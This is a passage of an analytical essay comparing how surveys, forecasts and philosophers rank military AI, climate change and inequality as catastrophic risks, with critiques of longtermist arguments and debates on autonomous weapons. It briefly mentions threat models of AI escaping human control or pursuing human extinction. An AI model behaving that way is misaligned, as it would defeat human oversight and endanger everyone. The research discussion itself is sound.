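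| Permanence | Depends on whether humanity could recover from a nuclear war or remove an automated dictatorship (disputed) | Some damage to the planet is irreversible; permanent loss of humanity's future is unlikely (disputed) | Policy can reduce the harm, and child deaths have fallen; a permanent collapse is speculative |
| Probability | Unknown, because nobody has measured how far AI changes the chance of nuclear war (disputed) | Near certain for serious harm; small but uncertain for global catastrophe (disputed) | Certain for present harm; unknown for collapse (disputed) |
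| Time horizon | Some deaths already; a nuclear crisis could unfold within minutes or hours | Harm now, growing over decades, with some effects lasting for centuries | Harm every year; any contribution to collapse would probably take decades or longer |
| Directness | Weapons kill directly, but most of the risk at the largest scale comes through nuclear war | Both a direct cause and a risk factor; the balance is uncertain (disputed) | Mainly a risk factor, acting through disease, hunger and weak institutions (disputed) |
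| Quality of evidence | Some battlefield evidence; war games and reasoning for nuclear risk, with much information secret | Strong for warming and many physical effects; weak for mass death and collapse | Strong for deaths linked to poverty; moderate for disaster response; weak for collapse |

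## How published rankings order the threats

Few published rankings use all the criteria in that comparison. An organisation usually chooses a group of people, a period and a list of threats, then asks one or two questions. Each of these choices can greatly change a threat's rank. In one prominent survey, AI ranked 30th out of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, although the same people judged both periods.

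### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of 1,302 people in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society, carried out in August and September 2025, before the war against Iran and the Zaporizhzhia strike. The Forum recruits respondents through its own network, so they are not a random sample of experts. About 38 per cent work in business and 10 per cent in government, and 37 per cent live in Europe, compared with 6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

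The Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It doesn't put a number on "significant", and its 33 risks range from nuclear weapons and melting ice sheets to labour shortages and online harassment.

Respondents first chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They then rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

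| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Inequality | 10th | 7th | 7th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd | 5th | 12th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd | 28th | 20th |

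AI's rise from 30th to 5th is the largest of any risk, and the obvious explanation is that people expect AI to become more powerful. The way the Forum counts answers probably explains much of why AI came 8th for 2026 alone but only 30th over two years. Only 4 per cent of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI as the most likely crisis, but that was enough for 8th place because most risks received even fewer votes. The two-year severity ranking also includes the opinions of respondents who were not worried about AI.

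Suppose 100 people rate two risks. Ten give risk A a 7 and the other 90 give it a 3, while everyone gives risk B a 4.

- Average for risk A: (10 × 7 + 90 × 3) ÷ 100 = 3.4
- Average for risk B: 4

Risk A could easily get more first-choice votes than risk B even though B has the higher average. A risk that seriously worries a small group will tend to rank higher when each person can name only one.

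"Likely impact" could also mean either the harm a risk would do if it happened or the expected harm after accounting for its probability. Over a two-year horizon, respondents ranked online harms 12th and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 28th. Many respondents must have taken probability into account, because this order makes little sense as a comparison of the worst possible outcomes. The ranking therefore does not show that experts consider online harms worse than nuclear war.

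A fall in rank need not mean that people expect less harm. Armed conflict drops from 5th to 12th in the ten-year ranking because the severity scores of other risks rise by more. The only risk rated less severe over ten years than over the shorter period is geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals.

The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which five risks most threatened their own country over the next two years. An economic downturn or inflation came first in many countries, AI in three, and inequality in Chad. A business leader in Brazil or Egypt may have good reason to worry more about a recession than about a worldwide catastrophe.

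### Where the Forum's list puts military AI

Military AI has no category of its own on the Forum's list. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers intended or unintended harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies from advances in AI. A civilian death caused by an autonomous weapon could fall under this category or "state-based armed conflict". A nuclear launch after a false alarm would belong under biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, and an AI-enabled attack on a command network under "cyber insecurity".

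A respondent worried only about military AI could therefore have scored any of four risks highly. Over two years, these ranked 30th, 5th, 28th and 6th. The Forum suggests that AI ranked low over this period because people thought its dangers were still distant, or because they counted them as part of armed conflict or disinformation.

The list also divides up climate change, but this gives it more than one place in the top ten. The Forum classes climate change as a "structural force", a long-term shift that influences other risks, and lists effects such as extreme weather and critical changes to Earth systems separately. Five of the top ten risks over ten years are environmental. As a single category, climate change might still come first, but it would take up only one place.

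Military AI gets much more attention in the report's text than in its ranking. The Forum includes autonomous weapons among the new dangers from technology. In the chapter on AI, it describes a scenario in which an automated warning system misreads a missile test and provokes a response from another state's AI, starting a war that nobody intended. The Forum also warns that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train a military system, or forge orders and battlefield footage that deceive officers and software.

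That chapter draws on the survey, other research, and interviews and workshops with experts. It also covers unemployment, deepfakes and the gradual loss of human control over society. AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking may reflect any of these worries, and there is no way to tell how much is due to military uses.

### What "most interconnected" means

Inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year in a row. To measure this, the Forum gave each respondent ten risks at random and, for each one, asked which other risks it would be likely to trigger, up to five. It then counted each link for both the risk that was the cause and the risk that was the effect.

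In a ranking by interconnection, a risk can rank first mainly because other problems make it worse. Suppose respondents name one risk as a cause 10 times and as an effect 40 times, for a total of 50, and another as a cause 40 times and as an effect 5 times, for a total of 45. The first has the higher total, but a government trying to prevent further crises would probably do better to work on the second.

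In the report's preface, Zahidi (2026), the Forum's managing director, describes inequality as "fuelling other global risks". This may well be true, but the combined count doesn't establish it. The count also doesn't show how much inequality raises the chance of another disaster, which Ord's measure of a risk factor requires. It does suggest that many respondents see inequality as part of other problems.

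### Five risks without an order

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers AI in military decision-making as one of five risks, alongside climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction and near-Earth asteroids. In his foreword, the foundation's adviser Jens Orback calls the five "today's most threatening global catastrophic risks", but he gives no formal selection criteria and does not rank them.

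The definition of a global catastrophic risk does not explain the omission of inequality either. DKKV, a German disaster-reduction organisation, summarises the definition as covering "developments" as well as events, so deaths linked to poverty and inequality could plausibly qualify. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the foundation considers inequality less harmful.

The foundation's report labels military AI "Risk 4", which is a chapter number, not a rank. The list also includes asteroids, which most researchers think pose a far smaller risk this century than nuclear war.

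Garcia argues in her chapter that armed forces adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but create new uncertainty by doing so. A system may behave unpredictably when a battle doesn't resemble its training data, or when an enemy has tampered with that data. Rivalry also pushes states to deploy such systems before testing them enough. Garcia is most concerned about nuclear command.

Garcia also argues that the time to regulate military AI is running out, because armed forces will find these systems hard to remove once they depend on them. This could justify giving military AI priority over a larger threat that governments can still address later. But she does not estimate a probability or a death toll, so her chapter can't show whether military AI is a greater danger than climate change.

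### Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* includes the best-known numerical ranking of existential risks. He estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

- **AI that escapes human control:** 1 in 10
- **Engineered pandemics:** 1 in 30
- **Nuclear war:** 1 in 1,000
- **Climate change:** 1 in 1,000
- **Asteroids and comets:** 1 in 1,000,000

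Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from climate change by that factor, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times as large. Errors of that size could, however, move engineered pandemics above AI.

Military AI is not on Ord's list, and his figure for AI mostly concerns AI that escapes human control. If military AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, it would add 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of that figure. Military AI could matter more if it also made great-power war, Ord's main example of a risk factor, more likely. Inequality is not listed because Ord divides the risk by direct cause.

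In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since his 2020 book, largely because the most extreme emissions scenarios had become less plausible. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the weakening of arms control. The book had rated the two risks as equal, so these changes would put nuclear war ahead.

### The forecasting tournament

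The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts, many of them specialists in a particular threat. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could revise their estimates.

The organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction before 2100. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The table gives the median estimates. The experts' figures for each threat come from specialists in that threat.

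| Threat | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. One likely reason is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI system with the goal of killing everyone might keep trying. Which threat ranks higher therefore depends on whether the aim is to prevent mass death or extinction. Neither comparison separates military AI from other AI.

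The experts' estimates were usually higher, and months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute compared some of the short-term forecasts with events. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems did so in 2025. People who made better short-term forecasts did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the results didn't show which group was right about extinction.

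### RAND, the Doomsday Clock and the Munich index

RAND wrote its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the Department of Homeland Security in response to the US law on global catastrophic risk. Henry Willis and colleagues considered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear conflict and AI, but did not combine them into a single ranking. They judged that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

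Willis and colleagues treated AI partly as something that could make other catastrophes, including nuclear war, more likely. Inequality was not one of their six threats, but they included a failure to advance human development among the conditions that could increase the risk. Both AI and inequality can therefore count as risk factors in their assessment, though only AI has its own chapter.

The Doomsday Clock combines all the threats it covers into one figure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists after the first atomic bombs, created the clock in 1947 to show how close humanity is to a man-made catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) reports that the board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight,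 the closest it has ever been.

The change doesn't correspond to any particular increase in probability. It also can't show whether AI or climate change contributed more, since the board sets one time for nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together. The board's reasons are more informative than the time itself. The board is concerned that the United States, Russia and China are adding AI across their armed forces, and it wants them to discuss limits, especially for nuclear command.

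The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) describes the use of AI in military logistics and planning as relatively harmless but warns about AI in decisions to use weapons, even if a person makes the final choice.

In its statement, the board calls the rise of autocracy a "threat accelerant" and not an existential threat in itself, which is very close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. The board does not mention inequality, but someone who thinks inequality weakens international cooperation could make a similar case for including it.

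The Munich Security Index measures public opinion instead. Its organisers survey people in the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa about risks to their own country. The index lists climate change, rising inequality, and autonomous robots or AI as separate risks, but it doesn't distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Each risk's score combines answers about its size, severity, direction and imminence with answers about how prepared the country is. Two risks may therefore have similar scores because people expect one to be severe and feel unprepared for the other.

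### What surveys, forecasts and expert selections can establish

The methods differ so much that a place in one ranking often has no equivalent in another.

| Ranking | Question and period | AI | Climate change | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Average severity over two years | 30th | Extreme weather 4th, Earth systems 24th | 7th |
| World Economic Forum | Average severity over ten years | 5th | Extreme weather 1st, Earth systems 3rd | 7th |
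| Global Challenges Foundation | Great threats today, no fixed period | Military decision-making listed, no rank | Listed, no rank | Not listed |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1st | Equal with nuclear war, far below AI | Not listed |
| Forecasting tournament, superforecasters | Death of over 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 | Below nuclear weapons | No comparable estimate | No comparable estimate |
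| Forecasting tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Above nuclear weapons | No comparable estimate | No comparable estimate |
| RAND | Catastrophic risks and their direction over the next decade | Assessed, no overall rank | Assessed, no overall rank | Not a separate threat |
| Doomsday Clock | Overall closeness to man-made catastrophe, no fixed period | Included, no rank | Included, no rank | Not mentioned |

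A perception survey is good evidence of what a group of people worries about. If the questions and the mix of respondents stay much the same, it can also show how those worries change. Environmental risks fell in the Forum's two-year ranking between 2024 and 2025, for example, even though the climate did not become safer. Zahidi says the report does not offer predictions.

Forecasts can be more informative because they give the probability of a defined event by a particular date. This puts different threats on the same scale, and people can eventually check short-term forecasts against what happened. Nobody can check an extinction forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, so the tournament's organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting each other's answers to the long-term questions. This encourages careful thought but can also reward a shared mistake.

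An expert list such as the foundation's is most useful for the arguments behind it. Readers can check whether Garcia has described a plausible route to nuclear war without first agreeing on how likely it is. But a list of five threats can't show that the fifth is worse than a sixth the editors left out, or how money should be divided among threats.

Forecasts about military AI would be more useful if forecasters estimated its effect directly. They could estimate the chance of nuclear use by 2035 if nuclear-armed states keep AI out of their warning systems, and the chance if they rely on it heavily. The difference would roughly show how much risk AI adds, although forecasters would have to allow for the possibility that states might adopt AI because tensions were already rising. Only one of the two conditions could come true, so at most one estimate could be compared with what happened.

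## Objections to ranking threats by their worst outcome

Ord's ranking puts AI that escapes human control far above climate change because it counts only existential catastrophes. Someone who used the same evidence but counted harm to people alive today could rank the threats very differently. The best-known argument for giving existential risks priority is Bostrom's, and critics have attacked almost every step of it.

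### Bostrom's argument for priority

Bostrom holds that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. His argument has four premises:

- The future could contain an enormous number of good lives.
- An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value, so it would be far worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers.
- People alive today can make such a catastrophe a little less likely.
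- People should compare projects by their expected value.

If all four are true, a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh a large, certain benefit to people alive today. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Bostrom's own illustration, in which the Earth supports one billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for 100 years, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million:

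- Expected gain: 10<sup>16</sup> × 1/100,000,000 = 100 million lives

Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets can save a life from malaria for about $5,000. Saving 100 million lives at that price would cost $500 billion, so on Bostrom's figures the project would be a better buy than bed nets if it cost less than that. Bostrom considers his figures conservative because they leave out digital minds and people on other planets.

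### Thorstad's arithmetic

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count as much as present ones and that expected value is the right measure. He objects that preventing extinction in this century does nothing to prevent it in the next. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The risk in each century would have to be below about 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Ord's estimate for the present century, one in six, is roughly 90,000 times higher.

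The same project looks much less valuable if it reduces risk only in this century and later centuries are dangerous too. If the risk is the same in every century, the expected number of lives at stake is the number of lives in one century divided by the risk per century.

| Risk in each century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected gain from the project | Price below which it beats bed nets |
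|---|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years after this century | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100 million lives | $500 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10,000 lives | $50 million |
| 1 per cent | 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,000 lives | $5 million |
| 20 per cent | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 50 lives | $250,000 |

High estimates of existential risk therefore weaken Bostrom's argument if the risk is expected to persist. In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth no more than halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. The first change lowers the risk by ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is a tenth as long on average.

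The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Bostrom's project would then gain at most 300 lives, even with no later risk. Birth rates could recover, and nobody can predict them reliably over centuries. But Thorstad points out that they are falling even in the groups that now have the most children.

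Settling other planets would not necessarily support the larger figures. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, reducing extinction risk is better than a good health programme if the later risk stays below about 1.3 per cent a century. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. If they instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the limit falls to about 0.15 per cent.

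Defenders of the priority argument can reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea often credited to Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology makes the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a very low level if people learn to manage it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent would be worth as much as 20 centuries of human life at the present level. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, it would be worth about 2.8 centuries. Supporters therefore need a good reason to think that the danger will pass soon and that the risk will stay low for a very long time afterwards, and Thorstad does not think they have one.

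His models still leave a strong case for large reductions in risk. Even ten years of life for everyone on Earth is an enormous benefit. But the models undermine the claim that a reduction too small to measure will automatically outweigh help for people in need today.

### Contested values

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values behind the argument. They call Bostrom's approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs:

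- **Transhumanism:** people should explore ways of living beyond present human biology.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- **Strong longtermism:** effects on the far future can matter more than effects on people alive today.

Few people hold all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may still be true, but consider it risky to rely on one when philosophers disagree so widely.

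The critics' best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Because humanity never reaches technological maturity in this future, Bostrom's definition classes it as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. Bostrom could say that one is much worse than the other, but a rule that prioritizes preventing both would direct resources against a future many people would be glad to have.

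Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot protect humanity's potential before deciding what it is. They concede that extinction is an easier case, since many moral views oppose it without appealing to vast future populations. They also suggest identifying dystopias that most moral views would reject. A worldwide dictatorship kept in power by automated weapons would probably qualify, so this objection does little to lower the ranking of military AI.

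Cremer and Kemp also want more democratic control over decisions about existential risk, because the remedies can be dangerous. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might call for extremely intrusive surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Ord's book recommends making advanced AI safe through research rather than stopping its development. The people these choices would affect may reasonably disagree with both.

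A vote would have limits, since future generations cannot take part and the public may underestimate unfamiliar dangers. These limits are a reason to give citizens good information and time to deliberate, but they do not justify leaving the choice to a small group of researchers and donors.

### Whose losses count as recoverable?

Bostrom's second premise compares existential catastrophes with disasters from which humanity recovers, but humanity can recover from a disaster that permanently destroys a particular people. His 2002 essay gives the annihilation of "several Indian nations" as an example of a local risk. Kyle Powys Whyte points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the kind of collapse that others fear. A ranking based only on whether humanity survives gives little weight to the end of a language, a culture or a community.

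*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection on behalf of the global South. It argues that wealthy groups in the North use existential risk to attract investment in digital technology while ignoring actual suffering. It cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that began before today's language models. It questions whether existential risk should come first, without dismissing it, and asks whose livelihood is at stake.

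In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) criticise the claim that longtermism takes the standpoint of all humanity. Its leading advocates come mostly from the technology industry and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and neither group is representative of the world. They cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found none from Africa or South America. They add that many moral traditions outside the West begin with duties to family, neighbours and community, whereas utilitarians begin with total well-being.

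An idea can be true whatever the background of its supporters, and extinction would kill everyone in Kenya too. A nuclear war between northern states could also starve people in countries that had no part in it. People in the global South therefore have much to gain from preventing such a war, but little influence over the governments that could start one. The objection is strongest when a global plan burdens people who had no say in it, or when a ranking treats the loss of their community as minor because others would survive.

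### Preventing extinction for the sake of people alive now

Jecker and colleagues also argue that people who never exist because of an extinction are not wronged by it. If they are right, Bostrom's second premise is much weaker, but extinction would still kill everyone alive. Reducing its probability by 1 in 10,000 would save 830,000 lives in expectation. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, that reduction would be more cost-effective than bed nets as long as it cost less than about $4.2 billion.

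The case for prevention does not need longtermism. In *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk from AI seriously, the philosopher Price (2024) is mainly concerned with the eight billion people now alive and mentions the future of the biosphere only briefly. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births.

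Leaving out future generations can change how threats rank. Suppose one threat has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and another has a 20 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The second has twice the expected deaths among people alive today, but the first could rank higher if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

- Chance of killing everyone: 0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths
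- Chance of killing a tenth: 0.2 × 830 million = 166 million expected deaths

Someone who counts only people alive now should rank a threat that would leave survivors above one that would kill everyone if its expected death toll is higher. On Bostrom's argument, the threat that would kill everyone could still be far worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Leaving out future generations therefore tends to raise the ranking of nuclear war, and of military AI as a possible contributor to it, relative to threats that would leave no survivors.

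### Speculation and false precision

Even if extinction is as bad as Bostrom thinks, an expected-value ranking needs probabilities. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers give too much attention to hazards for which they can imagine a complete story of extinction, and that a field searching for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Nobody has built the future AI systems in these stories, so nobody can yet rule out the many ways they might kill everyone. Climate projections have to fit a large body of evidence, so the worst outcomes of climate change can look less threatening by comparison.

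*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, calls this false precision. The chance that a coin lands heads can be measured by repeated trials, but estimates of the danger from advanced AI come from expert opinion. Multiplying such an estimate by a nearly infinite number of future lives still gives a nearly infinite result. Rights and dignity, which are much harder to put into numbers, then drop out of the comparison.

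Loi and colleagues also suspect a bias towards short causal chains. They describe a longer route to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and governments cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. They admit that measuring the bias would take more research.

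Price replies that thin evidence is a poor reason to ignore a danger when being wrong could be disastrous. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. The engineers also had no large set of trials. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Price thinks the threshold for taking a risk seriously should fall as the possible harm rises, just as emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

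A common objection is that this rule would let anyone demand action by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that people should listen to relevant experts, and that many leading AI scientists consider the probability of disaster from AI far from tiny. His rule is a good reason to investigate such warnings, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend or whether AI should rank above climate change, whose worst outcomes also need more study.

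### Reducing vulnerability

Disaster-risk researchers often focus less on ranking hazards than on making societies less vulnerable. Cremer and Kemp note that a volcanic eruption too small to appear on a list of extinction threats could still do catastrophic damage if it struck infrastructure that many countries depend on.

*Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) uses a literature review, a survey and expert consultations to study how hazards become global catastrophes when they strike vulnerable societies. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction developed this approach with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the International Science Council and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The worst hazards can affect several systems at once and overwhelm the usual means of response.

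The report still considers hazards, and according to the International Science Council it identifies ten, including geological, biological, technological and social ones. Planners need a list like this because a backup power supply that would help after an earthquake might fail in a cyberattack. But officials can start strengthening hospitals, food supplies and communications before anyone agrees on which catastrophe is most likely.

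### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics also object to the effects of accepting the priority argument. Jecker and colleagues compare alarm about AI to "chicken little", the folk-tale character who thinks the sky is falling. They argue that dramatic warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now and from the fair distribution of its benefits, particularly for disadvantaged groups. Loi and colleagues argue similarly and add that a focus on distant catastrophes benefits AI companies because such catastrophes do not threaten their current business. Both groups of critics say they take long-term or existential risks seriously.

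The claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harm depends on several causal steps, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out. For example, the warnings might increase investment in AI, and that investment might then distract people. But ChatGPT may have caused the increase in both investment and existential concern. Even if the warnings did attract money, people did not necessarily pay less attention to discrimination or job losses.

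In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

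Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

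Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, the existential headlines did seem to distract from immediate harms, lowering their perceived impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction, which could easily have been chance.

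*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these results as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

The experiments measured people's answers after they had read a few headlines, not after months of news coverage. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the results do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory priorities. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about petitions and AI policy, but their main analysis concerns beliefs about risk, and even a change in support for a policy would not show what legislators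 did.

Advocates have their own reasons to talk about present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and find that people respond more to AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings may do little to distract the public from present harm, though donors and officials could react differently.

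Many measures could reduce both the current harms of AI and existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen want to connect research on existing AI with research on existential risk, because the systems that cause harm today may also make a later catastrophe more likely. Limits on AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could protect voters now and make it easier for governments to trust accurate information in a crisis. Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could support each other in theory, but think that in practice they don't when people treat existential risk as more important by definition.

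Jecker and colleagues note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, accepts that his view favours moving resources from present problems such as global poverty to existential risk. A donor with a fixed budget who follows that advice is deliberately diverting money from present problems. It is harder to establish whether this has reduced total spending on them. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research, but this figure does not show how the money would otherwise have been used. It would have saved about 67,000 lives if it had gone to malaria prevention at $5,000 per life saved, but if the donors would have kept it, charities working on present harm lost nothing.

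## Disputes over calling military AI a catastrophic risk

Even people who want limits on military AI disagree about whether to call it a catastrophic risk. Humanitarian groups can consider a weapon unacceptable even if it kills far fewer than a million people. Some researchers and donors think the campaign against autonomous weapons pays too little attention to catastrophe. Others fear that talk of catastrophe has made it easier for armed forces to adopt unsafe systems. Several governments reject the premise and argue that military AI can reduce harm.

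### Law, dignity and accountability

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, objects that people who activate an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), this makes it hard to follow the rules requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't properly make any of these judgements.

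The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow others under restrictions. In a working paper for government experts, the ICRC (2026) also supported requirements that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Better software could weaken the objection to unpredictable weapons, but would not answer the moral objection to machines that target people. Even if a machine mistook civilians for soldiers in 1 per cent of attacks and human soldiers did so in 3 per cent, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would oppose letting the machine choose whom to kill. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes his reasons, including that machines cannot understand the value of human life and that nobody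 can hold an object accountable.

Governments opposed to new rules on autonomous weapons answer that the laws of war already apply to them, so a commander who uses one unlawfully is responsible. This principle works well when the commander chose the target, but it is harder to apply when software chose a person the commander had never seen and investigators must establish what the commander could have foreseen.

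None of these objections depends on how many people die. Human Rights Watch (2021) based its case for a treaty on humanitarian law, ethics, human rights, accountability and security, and only the security argument depends much on wider consequences. The strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, far fewer than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe, but it still raises all the questions about who chose the target and who should answer for it.

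Some campaigners nonetheless call military AI a catastrophic risk. Stuart Russell, who created the film *Slaughterbots*, has argued that autonomy makes small drones capable of mass destruction, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups describe the issue in existential terms. This framing gets attention, and governments already accept that weapons of mass destruction need special rules. But opponents can then dispute whether a swarm could kill that many people, even though winning that dispute would not settle whether a smaller attack was lawful.

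The humanitarian case also does not cover many military uses of AI. A state could obey both bans the ICRC wants and still use AI to sort warnings of nuclear attack or recommend thousands of targets to its officers.

### Strategic risks beyond "killer robots"

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks this omission is serious. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could increase the risk of great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI. This is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. The report emphasises the dangers of faster decisions, automation bias, complicated systems that fail in unexpected ways, and military competition that leads developers to neglect safety.

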